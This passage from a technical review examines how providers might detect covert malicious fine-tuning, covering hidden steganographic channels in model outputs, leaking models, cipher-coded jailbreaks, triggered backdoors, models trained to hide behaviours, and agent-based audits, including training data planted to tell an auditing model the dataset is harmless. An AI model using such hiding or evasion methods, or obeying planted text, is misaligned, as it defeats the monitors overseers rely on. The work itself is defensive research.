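It also needs a good way to combine the scores, which is difficult. Looking only for the most suspicious item encourages the sender to spread the message thinly, while counting how many items look a little suspicious encourages the sender to put everything into a few. Ker describes this as a game in which neither side has a single best strategy, and only a few special cases had been solved when he gave his lecture. He showed that under mild conditions the square root law also holds for batches, so a sender with a hundred times as many images can hide only ten times as much.

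The varied phrasings that Davies and colleagues used should be detectable by pooling many replies. Unless the replies follow exactly the same distribution as honest ones, the evidence against the customer grows in proportion to the number of replies pooled.

### When the sender can copy the cover exactly

If each message has a relative entropy of zero, pooling messages doesn't help a detector, because the total is still zero. Wang and Moulin (2007), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, study systems that meet this condition and point out that no statistical test can reliably detect them. The square root law doesn't apply to these systems, and the amount a sender can hide grows in proportion to the size of the cover.

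Ker lists two ways to achieve this. A sender who knows the exact cover distribution can match it. Otherwise, a sender with an unlimited supply of covers can keep drawing new ones until one happens to fit the message, but this takes a lot of work and hides very little data. Neither is practical for hiding much in photographs, since nobody knows their exact distribution.

Language models make the first way practical because the sender can read off the exact probability of each possible next token. Normally, software picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Provably secure steganography with a language model replaces some of that randomness with a message scrambled with a secret key. The receiver, who has the key and the same model, can recover the message from the tokens. To everyone else, the text looks like any other output of the model.

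*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) describes a method with zero relative entropy at every token. It uses about 100% of the available capacity, which depends on how uncertain the model is. A choice between two equally likely tokens can carry 1 bit, while a choice between tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% can carry only 0.08 bits on average. Earlier methods with zero relative entropy left some of this capacity unused. The new method is also fast, hiding up to 1,555 bits per second in text from GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

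"Provably secure" needs two qualifications here. The guarantee holds only against detectors with realistic computing power, because the scrambling comes from a pseudo-random number generator. It also covers only comparisons with the model's own normal output. If the warden expects letters from a person or a different model, the text will still differ from those letters, though hiding a message doesn't increase the difference. Yan and Murawaki treat this difference as a limit of the language model itself and leave it aside.

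A customer of a fine-tuning API can't apply such a method directly to the tuned model's answers, because the method requires control over how the software picks each token, which happens on the provider's servers. The customer can only try to train the code into the model.

### What changes when the detector also has the model

The classical warden sees only messages. The provider sees messages and a trained model, and the rule that processing never increases relative entropy now works in its favour. Throwing the model away and keeping the messages is a kind of processing, so

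$$D(\text{messages and model}) \;\ge\; D(\text{messages})$$

Even if the messages alone were perfectly secure, inspecting the model might still reveal the attack. The inequality doesn't guarantee this, since its two sides could be equal, and it doesn't help anyone find a test that works.

There is a reason to expect a real difference, though. Let $Q$ be the distribution from which the attacker's training responses come, $P_0$ the original model and $P_1$ the fine-tuned one. On new examples of the same kind, the average improvement in log probability is

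$$\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log_2 P_1(y \mid x) - \log_2 P_0(y \mid x)\right] = D(Q\,\|\,P_0) - D(Q\,\|\,P_1)$$

with each relative entropy averaged over the prompts. If the responses followed exactly the distribution that the original model would have produced for the same prompts, $D(Q\,\|\,P_0)$ would be zero and no training could improve on it. Data that teaches a new code therefore has to differ somewhere from the original model's behaviour. As in the attack by Davies and colleagues, the difference can lie only in which normal response goes with which prompt. A model that has learned the code must differ from the original too. (Relative entropy also limits how much a fine-tuned model's answers can carry before they look abnormal.)

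But honest customers also fine-tune a model to make it differ from the original. The right cover distribution for a provider is therefore the whole range of benign fine-tunes, and nobody knows that distribution any better than they know the distribution of photographs. The attack may also add less to the model than it seems to, because if a current model can already read the code, training only has to stop it from refusing coded requests.

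Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, suggest a method that doesn't need a cover distribution. They study language models that might hide their reasoning in normal-looking text, where nobody has a set of texts known to be free of hidden content. They measure how much a text helps two readers of similar ability, one who may know the code and one who doesn't. Suppose a text raises the first reader's score on a task from 40% to 90% and the second reader's from 40% to 50%. The first reader gains 40 percentage points more than the second, and this difference measures the hidden information, even if the text looks ordinary. A provider could try the same comparison with the fine-tuned model as the first reader and the original as the second, though it would need some coded text and a task on which knowing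 the code helps.

All this supports the hypothesis that training a model to use a hidden code changes it in ways that benign fine-tuning rarely does, and that a provider can detect these changes without knowing the code. Only experiments can test this hypothesis. It would be wrong if benign fine-tunes varied so much that the changes couldn't be distinguished from normal variation, or if detecting the changes required knowing the code.

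## How much can be hidden before a fine-tuned model's outputs look abnormal?

The simplest universal detector would measure how much a fine-tuned model's outputs differ from the original's and flag the model if the difference exceeds a threshold. The provider can measure this easily because it has both models, but choosing the threshold is hard because customers pay for fine-tuning to change the outputs.

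### What counts as normal

Comparing a model with the original can reveal very small changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They do this ten times for each of two models and average each token's log probability. Then they check whether the averages differ by more than they would if the twenty samples were randomly shuffled between the models. On 290 altered versions of five small open models, the test had an AUROC of 0.915, and it could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA changes were harder to detect with every method they tried.

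The test is meant for people who want to know whether a company has quietly changed the model they use, so it does not distinguish one kind of change from another. A provider that used it to screen fine-tuning jobs would flag nearly every customer.

"Normal" therefore has to mean the spread of benign fine-tunes. The original model is only the point from which to measure. Suppose the shift varies between benign customers with a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$, and the provider estimates each model's shift from $m$ prompts, with noise $\sigma_w$ per prompt. If covert training adds $\Delta$ to the shift, the number of standard deviations separating attacks from benign models is

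$$d = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m}}$$

More prompts reduce the noise but not $\sigma_b$, because honest customers still differ from each other. If shifts follow a bell curve and $\Delta$ equals $\sigma_b$, a detector with a 1% false positive rate catches at most about 9% of attacks, even with unlimited prompts. Catching 75% requires a $\Delta$ three times as large as $\sigma_b$. Pooling more text from one model helps much more when the warden knows what innocent letters look like.

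*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) gives rough figures for how much ordinary fine-tuning shifts a model's outputs. Across 66 pairs of public models, each a fine-tuned model and its base, the median relative entropy is 0.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.95 for random pairs of models of the same type. An English token is about four bytes long, so 0.40 bits per byte is roughly 1.6 bits per token. Some of these public models may have been retrained much more heavily than a typical customer's model, so a provider would need to collect its own figures.

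Harmless fine-tuning can also greatly reduce a model's abilities. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 5,000 invented news passages. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 80.7 to 65.8, and its maths score fell from 49.9 to 24.5. The losses were smaller with biomedical documents, and also with LoRA. Lost ability alone therefore doesn't show that a model was fine-tuned maliciously. It is also partly related to the shift in outputs, since *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that relative entropy from the original model, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets.

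The fairest comparison for a covertly trained model is a control fine-tuned from the same original model, using the same settings and similar prompts but ordinary responses. A detector that distinguishes covertly trained models from the original model may only be detecting that they were fine-tuned.

### What readers noticed in leaking models

The best measurements of outputs come from the leakage setting, in which a model takes a secret from its prompt and hides it in normal-looking text. Meier and colleagues had three people judge outputs from their leaking models, TrojanStego. When the readers saw one output at a time, half of them clean, their majority vote was correct 79% of the time for Llama 8B and 80% for Ministral 8B. When they saw a clean and a leaking answer side by side, it was correct 91% and 86% of the time. The readers often noticed odd spelling or capital letters, which appeared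 where the hidden message ruled out the best token.

Unlike an ordinary user, the readers knew that some outputs came from compromised models. Meier and colleagues ran no automated steganalysis, and they don't report comparing the leaking models with benign fine-tunes.

The second omission matters because the leaking Llama's answers averaged 147 tokens, against 235 for the original, so counting tokens would help a lot in telling the two models apart. But the answers were short because the researchers had cut their training examples to 160 tokens to save computing time. A customer who trains a model on brief support replies would also get shorter answers, and an attacker could avoid them by using longer examples.

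### Bounds on the hidden payload

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal et al.) uses two bounds to argue that this kind of comparison is the wrong approach, because a model can hide a lot of data while shifting less than it would under ordinary fine-tuning.

Suppose each token has to carry $\log_2 n$ hidden bits. Every token in the vocabulary then stands for one of $n$ values, and the model has to prefer a token with the right value. Let $p$ be the original model's probabilities for the next token and $q$ the altered ones, and let $t^*$ be the most probable token with the right value. The altered model must make $t^*$ at least as probable as every other token. The first bound gives the smallest relative entropy that allows this:

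$$\min_q \sum_t q_t \log\frac{q_t}{p_t} \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_t \le q_{t^*} \text{ for all } t, \quad \sum_t q_t = 1$$

(This is $D(q\,\|\,p)$, the reverse of the direction in Cachin's bound.)

The cheapest solution raises $t^*$ and lowers the tokens that stand above it until they are all level. If there are $k$ such tokens, the common level $r$ is the geometric mean of the $k+1$ original probabilities. All other tokens keep their original values. The total is now

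$$Z = (k+1)\,r + \sum_{\text{other } t} p_t,$$

which is less than 1 unless nothing had to move, so the last step divides everything by $Z$. When one puts the result back into the relative entropy, the terms for the levelled tokens cancel, because $r$ is their geometric mean, and only $\log(1/Z)$ is left. If all $n$ values are equally likely, the original model's favourite token already has the right value with probability $1/n$, and then no change is needed. On average, therefore,

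$$\mathbb{E}[D] \;\ge\; \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\frac{1}{Z}\right]$$

In the paper's example, the two most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the rest share 0.2, and $t^*$ is the second most probable. Then $r = \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.387$ and $Z \approx 0.975$. The altered model gives each of the top two tokens a probability of about 0.397, and its KL divergence from the original model is 0.026 nats, or 0.037 bits. Westphal and colleagues apply this figure to $n = 1{,}024$ (ten hidden bits per token) and conclude that the divergence is much lower than one would expect from fine-tuning.

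The published figure depends heavily on the assumption that $t^*$ is always the runner-up. The top two tokens can represent only two of the 1,024 values, so for the rest the model has to promote a token from the remaining 0.2 of the probability. If each of the other 1,022 values has one token with an equal share, that token starts at about 0.0002, and the same formula gives 1.23 nats, or 1.8 bits, which is nearly fifty times the published figure.

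Even 1.8 bits per token is close to my rough conversion of the public fine-tunes' median, 1.6 bits.

The text would still look very strange, even with a normal-sized shift in probabilities. If the software always picks the most probable token, nearly every token would be one that the original model gave about a 1 in 5,000 chance.

The experiments used one bit per token, which makes the runner-up assumption much more reasonable. The most likely token has the right value half the time, so the average penalty in the example is only 0.013 nats.

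The second bound concerns perplexity, which measures how surprised a model is by a text. Here the fine-tuned model has to predict the original's favourite token. If the message requires a different token, the favourite can have a probability of at most one half. Otherwise it can have a probability of 1. Averaging the log probabilities over the two cases gives

$$\text{PPL} \;\ge\; 2^{(n-1)/n}$$

This minimum is 1.41 for one bit per token and stays below 2 for any number of bits, but a trained model may do much worse. In the example above, the original model already has a perplexity of 2 on its most likely token, and the altered model with the least relative entropy has a perplexity of about 2.5.

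Measurements on trained models therefore matter more than either bound. Westphal and colleagues found that most of their leaking models wrote about as coherently as the originals, though Ministral became clearly less coherent after full fine-tuning. Perplexity and relative entropy changed more noticeably than coherence, and both rose. Westphal and colleagues describe these rises as typical of heavy fine-tuning, but they base this on an earlier paper about a different training method and did not train a benign control. Their claim that output shifts can't separate leaking models from benign ones is plausible at one bit per token, but their experiment doesn't establish it.

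### Finding a channel and reading it

A defender who can't rely on the size of the shift could try to read the message. Westphal and colleagues define two measures of how well someone without the key can do this. Let $O$ be the tokens in the output, $b$ the hidden bits and $S$ the secret they encode. Then

$$R_{\text{bits}} = \max_{h}\ \text{Acc}(h(O),\, b), \qquad R_{\text{secret}} = \max_{h,\,g}\ \text{Acc}(g(h(O)),\, S)$$

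where $h$ is a classifier that guesses the bits from the text, $g$ is one that guesses the secret from those bits, and Acc is the share of correct guesses. They call a scheme unrecoverable if $R_{\text{bits}}$ is near 50%, which is what guessing gives, and $R_{\text{secret}}$ is negligible.

TrojanStego scored 100% on both measures. Westphal and colleagues' scheme scored lower on both, and models learned it more easily. With LoRA, it raised the share of new secrets that came through intact from 17% to 30% for Llama 8B and from 24% to 43% for Ministral 8B. In these tests, then, making the message harder to read did not make it less likely to come through intact. The scores depend on the classifiers, which were decision trees and small neural networks trained on outputs with known bits, and a stronger classifier might recover more.

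A defender can detect a hidden channel with a classifier that is too inaccurate to read it. Suppose a classifier guesses each bit correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors. It would recover a whole 32-bit secret about once in 13 million attempts. But if the defender plants 1,000 known secrets in prompts and checks all 32,000 bits, 60% accuracy is about 36 standard deviations above chance, so the defender could be sure that the text carries the secrets.

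This kind of evidence also avoids much of the calibration problem, because honest fine-tuning changes a model's style but should not make its word choice depend on a random secret. However, the defender has to know what to plant and what to look for.

### Comparing what two readers can do

Anwar and colleagues need no reference distribution, because they compare how much a text helps two readers. They call the reader who may know the code the receiver, and the one who doesn't the sentinel. If $I_{\text{rec}}$ and $I_{\text{sen}}$ are the two readers' improvements in accuracy, the steganographic gap and its normalised form are

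$$\Delta_{\text{steg}} = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}, \qquad \tilde\Delta_{\text{steg}} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

In the earlier example, the gains were 50 and 10 percentage points, so the normalised gap is 0.8 and the sentinel misses four-fifths of the useful information.

One of their experiments is close to covert fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while it inserted a backdoor into a program, and the task was to identify the backdoor's trigger from that reasoning. The gap grew as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 6,000 examples. The gap was smaller with a sentinel based on GPT-4.1 than with one based on GPT-5, possibly because models from the same family can partly read each other's ciphers. A provider that used the original model as its sentinel might therefore underestimate how much a customer has hidden.

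A fine-tuning service could take the coded text from the training file or from later traffic, and the task could be answering questions about a subject such as dangerous chemistry. If the text improves only the fine-tuned model's answers, it probably contains dangerous information that the original model can't decode. The choice of questions matters because benign customers also use private codes. A model trained on a company's part numbers will interpret a stock list better than the original does, but the list won't improve its answers about nerve agents.

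The measure also gives false alarms. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues hid loan applicants' nationality in written summaries in six ways, and the gap was positive every time, between 27 and 52 percentage points. Part of the largest gap arose because the sentinel was unfamiliar with the style of the summaries. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%.

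An attacker can also make the gap disappear. The fine-tuned model could deliberately do badly on the test, or the hidden information could concern something the provider didn't ask about. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite set of tasks, some hidden message produces no gap on any of them. A message can be useless until the reader learns some other fact. For example, a message containing only "the opposite of what the second letter says" helps neither model until the second letter arrives.

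### What the attacker pays

The private codes that Halawi and colleagues used could carry answers of any length, because the coded text didn't have to pass as ordinary prose. Natural-looking text can hide far less. Instructions of 300 words have about 1,800 characters. Hiding them would take 14,400 tokens, or roughly 11,000 words, at eight bits per character and one bit per token, as in TrojanStego. Compression could shorten the text a lot, but the model would have to learn to compress its answer as well as hide it.

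Such channels are also hard for models to learn. Meier and colleagues' LoRA-trained Llama got over 99% of bits right for secrets of up to 32 bits, but only 80% to 89% for secrets of 40 to 64 bits. It was trained only on 32-bit secrets, so more varied training would probably help. The skill can also transfer poorly to other kinds of prompts. One of Westphal and colleagues' Ministral models transmitted 78% of secrets intact on prompts like those in its training data, 61% on general instructions and none when asked to summarise Wikipedia passages.

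Further training can erase the channel. After Meier and colleagues' models were trained on about 1,500 benign examples, their share of correct bits fell from 96% to 65%, and they transmitted no secret intact. By contrast, Westphal and colleagues found that when the attacker mixed in ordinary data from the start, the channel remained about as reliable, or became more so, and the model regained much of the ability lost in covert training. The table gives the average change on four tests of knowledge and common sense, in percentage points, across four versions of the hiding scheme.

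| Model and training | Covert data only | Mixed with ordinary data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, LoRA | −9.1 to −18.1 | −2.7 to −7.3 |
| Llama 8B, full | −14.7 to −19.5 | −6.6 to −11.6 |
| Ministral 8B, LoRA | −9.9 to −19.4 | −3.3 to −4.9 |
| Ministral 8B, full | −31.3 to −33.0 | −20.3 to −24.9 |

The invented news passages lowered Qwen's score by 4.6 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of one of these tests. The models and tests differ, so this is only a rough guide, but losses of 10 to 30 points on general knowledge would probably stand out among benign fine-tunes, while losses of three to seven points probably would not. An attacker who uses LoRA, mixes in ordinary data and hides about one bit per token may therefore leave little for a general output test to find, but the answers would be very long and the channel would often garble the message.

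## Can an auditor expose the attack by questioning the model?

A provider can catch a covertly trained model by questioning it only if the prompts use the attacker's format. The auditor that Egler and colleagues described in October 2025 looks for that format in the training data and then tries it on the model.

### How an audit runs

The auditor is Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, with tools and written instructions but no special training. Its instructions are to inspect the data, form and test hypotheses, and finish with a risk score from 0 (no risk) to 10, backed by evidence. They don't mention any particular attack. The auditor can use the tools in any order.

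Suppose a customer has uploaded data in the scrambled-letter code from 2024. The auditor can request training examples one at a time. It can also have a smaller model read the whole file in chunks of 100 examples and copy out anything suspicious. In one published transcript, the auditor learned the code from three examples, then sent a harmful request in the code to both the original and the fine-tuned model. The original replied that the message looked scrambled. The fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in code, which the auditor decoded.

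One harmful answer could be a fluke, so the auditor can follow up with HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. Another model judges the answers. The auditor can change three things about the test: the system prompt $s$ (instructions that the model receives before the user's message), a function $f$ that rewrites each request, and a function $g$ that rewrites each answer before the judge reads it. For a model $M$ and requests $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the result is

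$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\Big(g\big(M(s, f(x_i))\big)\Big)$$

where $J$ is 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. To test a coded attack, $f$ encodes the request and $g$ decodes the answer. To test a backdoor, $f$ adds the trigger. If $f$ and $g$ change nothing and $s$ is an ordinary system prompt, this is the plain benchmark, which is a fixed safety test of the kind that covert fine-tuning is designed to pass.

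The auditor can run the same modified test on the original model. If both models give harmful answers, the prompt gets around the safety training, and fine-tuning isn't the cause.

### Eight attacks and five benign fine-tunes

Egler and colleagues reproduced eight published attacks by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service:

- Two attacks make the model misbehave under a particular system prompt. One gives it the persona of an absolutely obedient agent, and the other has it talk about safety policy and then answer anyway.
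- A third hides the examples that teach the obedient persona in a file that is 99% harmless.
- Two use the codes from Halawi and colleagues' study, scrambled letters and lines of verse.
- Two train the model on programs with security flaws, which can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. In one of these, the flawed programs appear only after a trigger.
- The last uses subliminal learning from a misaligned teacher, so the training data contains only lists of numbers.

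OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of these datasets. In the third attack, it flagged 10.75% of the public dataset that supplied the harmless 99% of the data, but none of the persona examples hidden among it.

The five benign models were meant to be hard cases. They were trained on general instructions, helpful chat, protein sequences matched with diseases, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The auditor examined every model 20 times with each set of tools, which made 160 audits of attacks and 100 of benign models per set.

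Reports from individual audits show why the form of the prompt matters. The table gives the share of benchmark answers that the judge classified as harmful.

| Attack | Ordinary prompts | Attacker's form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obedient persona | 10% | 84% |
| Safety talk, then an answer | 0.7% | 31.3% |
| Persona hidden in harmless data | 2.3% | 51.0% |
| Insecure code with a trigger | 6.3% | 40.3% |
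| Verse code | 14.3% | 34.7% |

In similar reports on the five benign models, 1.7% to 7.3% of answers to ordinary prompts were harmful. Three of the five attacks in the table fall within or below that range, so no threshold on the plain benchmark would catch them without also flagging at least one benign model. When the prompts are in the attacker's form, all five attacks are far above that range. The persona prompt had little effect on the original models, whose harmful rates were 0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5.3% for GPT-4.1.

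### What each tool contributes

The next table shows the share of attack audits the auditor flagged at three false positive rates. "Elicited benchmark" means the version the auditor can adapt to the suspected attack.

| Tools | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Querying the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Plain benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and querying | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
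| Data, querying, plain benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, querying, elicited benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, querying, summaries of the whole file | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| All tools except running code | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

An auditor that could only question the models found almost nothing. It was the same Claude Sonnet 4 and had the original model for comparison, but it had no reason to try one form of prompt before another. It could not realistically guess the scrambled-letter code, because there are about $4 \times 10^{26}$ ways to substitute the letters of the alphabet for one another. But Halawi and colleagues note that standard methods can break such a code with about 100 characters of coded text, which a few training examples would provide.

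Reading the data and then asking a few questions worked no better than reading the data alone. The gains came from testing hypotheses systematically. When the elicited benchmark replaced the plain one and the other tools stayed the same, detection rose from 1.9% to 45.3% with no false alarms, and from 35.6% to 47.7% at a 1% false positive rate. At a 5% rate, the change made no real difference. The elicited benchmark seems to have given the auditor better grounds for its highest scores, without helping it find many more attacks.

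Summaries of the whole file also help, because they cover examples the auditor may not read. A typical audit in which the auditor can see the data and query the model lasts about 24 turns. If 1% of a file is harmful, an auditor that reads 20 random examples has an 82% chance of missing all the harmful ones. Egler and colleagues credit the summaries with exposing the persona hidden in harmless data.

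Repeating the audit also helped. Ten auditors who could only inspect the data and query the model examined each model separately. An eleventh then read their conclusions, could consult their full transcripts, and investigated further before giving the final score. This caught 49.4% of the attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools. Flagging a model whenever any of the ten did would have been much worse. Ten independent auditors, each with a 1% false positive rate, would together flag nearly 10% of benign models, whereas an eleventh auditor can check whether a worrying report is correct.

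With all tools and a threshold of 9, the auditor caught each of the eight attacks at least once in 20 attempts. It did worst on subliminal learning. The verse code was harder for it than the scrambled letters, because it had to track each word's position in a longer text. Raising the allowed false positive rate from 1% to 5% increased overall detection by only about four percentage points, so most of the attacks it missed were not close to the threshold.

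### Questioning a model without its training data

The provider of a fine-tuning API always has the training data, but research on auditors without it shows that their success depends heavily on the hypothesis they test.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it when asked. An investigator agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in about 37% of attempts. This is far better than 1.4%, but the task was easier because the agent could submit up to ten guesses and there were no benign models for it to wrongly accuse. The agent did well on behaviours such as flattery, which appear in nearly every answer, and often failed on behaviours that depend on context.

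The agent did better, with success rates above 50%, when another model generated a wide variety of prompts for it. One of the audited models was relentlessly positive towards Anthropic researchers and normal with everyone else. The agent found this by having the audited model write messages that a user might send. Some began with the user introducing themselves as an Anthropic researcher, and the model responded to those with effusive praise. An auditor can therefore sometimes get ideas for what to test from the fine-tuned model's own output.

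Questioning the model won't reliably expose an attack with a narrow trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes sampling 512 short texts, without any prompt, from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and using it as a prompt would not have triggered the backdoor.

An auditor could also work through a fixed list of hypotheses. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, do this for attacks that make a model insert a chosen name or phrase whenever it performs a certain task, such as writing verse. Their method starts from 141 tasks with up to 30 prompts each. For each prompt, the original model writes a continuation of up to 64 tokens. Both models then read this text, and the method compares the probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$ that the original and the fine-tuned model give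 to the next token at each position:

$$D_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2} D(p_1 \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(p_0 \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_0 + p_1)$$

The method averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on relative entropy, over each task and keeps the three tasks with the largest averages. It then samples answers from both models on those tasks and looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and none of the original's.

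The method identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean ones. Many of the poisoned models it missed had barely learned the attack. Among the 53 that inserted the chosen content in at least 60% of their answers, it identified the right task for 45. But when Sun and colleagues removed the true task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

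A longer list of hypotheses also causes more false alarms. When the method searched for suspicious phrases in all 141 tasks, without narrowing them to three, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the poisoned ones. Even if each search had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 141 independent searches would flag 76% of clean models. Good evidence about where to look therefore reduces false alarms as well as saving time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which describes Anthropic's forerunner of Egler and colleagues' auditor, similarly reports that searching the training data was one of the keys to finding an objective that researchers had hidden in a model.

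### Why a code can now give itself away

In 2024, GPT-4 could not decode the codes used by Halawi and colleagues, who thought better prompting or more capable models might manage it. An auditor needs to write in a code to question the fine-tuned model, and Claude Sonnet 4 could both read and write the codes.

The fine-tuning data has to be clear enough to teach the model the code, so a capable auditor may be able to learn it from the same examples. If the auditor is at least as good a learner as the model under attack, the attacker can't evade it simply by choosing a harder code. The auditor is still at a disadvantage because fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights using every example (over 20,000 in the verse-code dataset), while the auditor learns only from the few it reads during the audit.

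The two coded datasets were also easy to recognise as coded from the first examples, because their system prompts name the code and tell the model to reply in it. It is unknown how well the auditor would do if the code were never mentioned.

Familiarity with the attacks may also have helped the auditor. Egler and colleagues suspect that the model with the trigger received some of the highest scores because Claude's training data already included descriptions of such "sleeper agents". All eight attacks come from published papers. To the extent that the auditor was recognising attacks from its training data, it worked as a targeted detector, and its detection rate is weaker evidence of how well it would detect new attacks.

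### How far to trust the 1%

The headline false positive rate of 1% comes from one false alarm in 100 audits. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, and a rate at the upper end would mean wrongly flagging about one in 18 honest customers.

Even this interval assumes that the audits were independent. They were 20 audits of each of five models, and a model that worries one auditor is more likely to worry the next. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the verdicts of two audits of the same model, the 100 audits are worth roughly

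$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{100}{1 + 19\rho}$$

independent ones. A correlation of 0.2 leaves about 21. If every audit of a model gave the same verdict, only five would be left, one for each model. Five independent observations with no false alarms at all would be consistent with a false positive rate as high as 52%.

The detection rate is also fragile because the scores are coarse. With all tools, a threshold of 9 catches 90 of the 160 attack audits and wrongly flags one benign audit. A threshold of 10 catches only ten attack audits and wrongly flags no benign ones. If one more benign audit had scored 9, a threshold of 9 would have exceeded the 1% limit on false positives, and the detection rate would have fallen from 56.2% to about 6%. A similar effect probably explains the very low detection rate at the 1% limit when the auditor has every tool except running code, so the results don't show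 that running code makes the auditor 13 times better.

Egler and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same 100 benign audits on which they report the false positive rate. A provider would have to fix the threshold in advance and then apply it to customers whose data looks nothing like those five datasets. The average over attacks is also unrepresentative of real use, because it weights all eight attacks equally and real attackers would prefer the ones that work.

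Studies in this area often test only a few benign models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. The three sabotage models had not been trained to conceal the sabotage. Two correct verdicts on benign models are compatible with a false positive rate as high as 84%, by the same calculation.

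The comparison between tool sets is more reliable than the exact rates. Access to the data raises the detection rate from 1.4% to 20.3% at a 1% false positive rate, and from 6.9% to 40.4% at 5%. A single extra false alarm couldn't produce both gaps.

### False alarms about real weaknesses

Some of the benign models had become less safe. In one audit, the auditor asked for ways to destroy property, using a well-known code that shifts each letter 13 places. The original GPT-4.1 decoded the request and refused it, but the version fine-tuned on general instructions gave a list. The protein model answered questions about biological weapons that the original had refused, as long as they looked like the protein questions in its training data. The Kashmiri model seemed to try to answer harmful requests in Kashmiri, though its replies were mostly gibberish, and the auditor gave the model a 4.

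Whether these are false alarms depends on what the provider wants to find. The protein model's high score is wrong as a judgement about the customer's intentions, but it may be useful as a warning about the model. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a benign model, so better questioning could produce more of these cases. The comparison with the original model helps only partly, because the protein model had in fact changed.

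Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, show how hard it can be to infer a customer's intent from the model's behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless data that a customer might submit to stop a model refusing reasonable requests. Afterwards, it gave harmful answers to 70.2% of the requests in a version of HEx-PHI. They also trained a small Llama model on harmless requests it had wrongly refused. This reduced its needless refusals from 8.8% to 0.4%, as an honest customer would want, but raised its rate of harmful answers from 11.3% to 87.3%.

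They then asked newer models to look for malicious intent in training data, without questioning any fine-tuned model. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged the obedient persona and the "safety talk, then an answer" attack every time. On Yoon and colleagues' own data, GPT-5.5 and Gemini flagged nothing and Claude flagged 8%. The researchers report no results for ordinary customers' files, so the perfect scores could come partly from a tendency to flag anything odd. Still, the results suggest that stronger auditors are better than Claude Sonnet 4 at reading training data but can't find intent that leaves no trace in it. A plain safety test would easily catch the model trained on Yoon and colleagues' data, because it answers harmful requests in plain English.

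### Where the auditor should fail

An auditor that gets its hypotheses from the data will struggle if the data doesn't suggest the right one. Subliminal learning is the clearest case. In one audit of that model, the auditor gave a fairly high risk score of 6 because it thought prompts resembling the training data might bypass the model's safety training. The evidence didn't support this reason, since the original model had completed the same harmful sequences and the fine-tuned model gave slightly fewer harmful answers on the plain benchmark (4.3% against 5.3%). The benign model trained on insecure code for teaching also received a 6 in one audit, so no threshold could separate the two models in those audits.

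The attacks that Davies and colleagues describe are another hard case, because the message lies only in how normal responses are paired with prompts. An auditor would have to notice a statistical pattern across many examples, which is difficult when it receives them one at a time. The summary tool covers the whole file, but it relies on the smaller model to pick out suspicious lines, and here no line is suspicious. An auditor that wrote its own code to analyse the whole file might do better, but Egler and colleagues' auditor mostly used code for encoding and decoding.

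An auditor can also overlook a trigger that is in plain view. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with number lists, the trigger was the name Michael, in a file full of other names. Egler and colleagues expect their auditor to miss some triggers that depend on meaning, such as a topic, for similar reasons. An auditor could test every name or topic in a file, but that would bring back the problem of long lists.

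The attacker's dataset could also contain text designed to manipulate an auditing model that reads it, as Halawi and colleagues warned in 2024. Egler and colleagues describe training examples that tell the auditor the dataset is harmless and that it should ignore any sign to the contrary. They tried to distract their own auditor and failed, but they say a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

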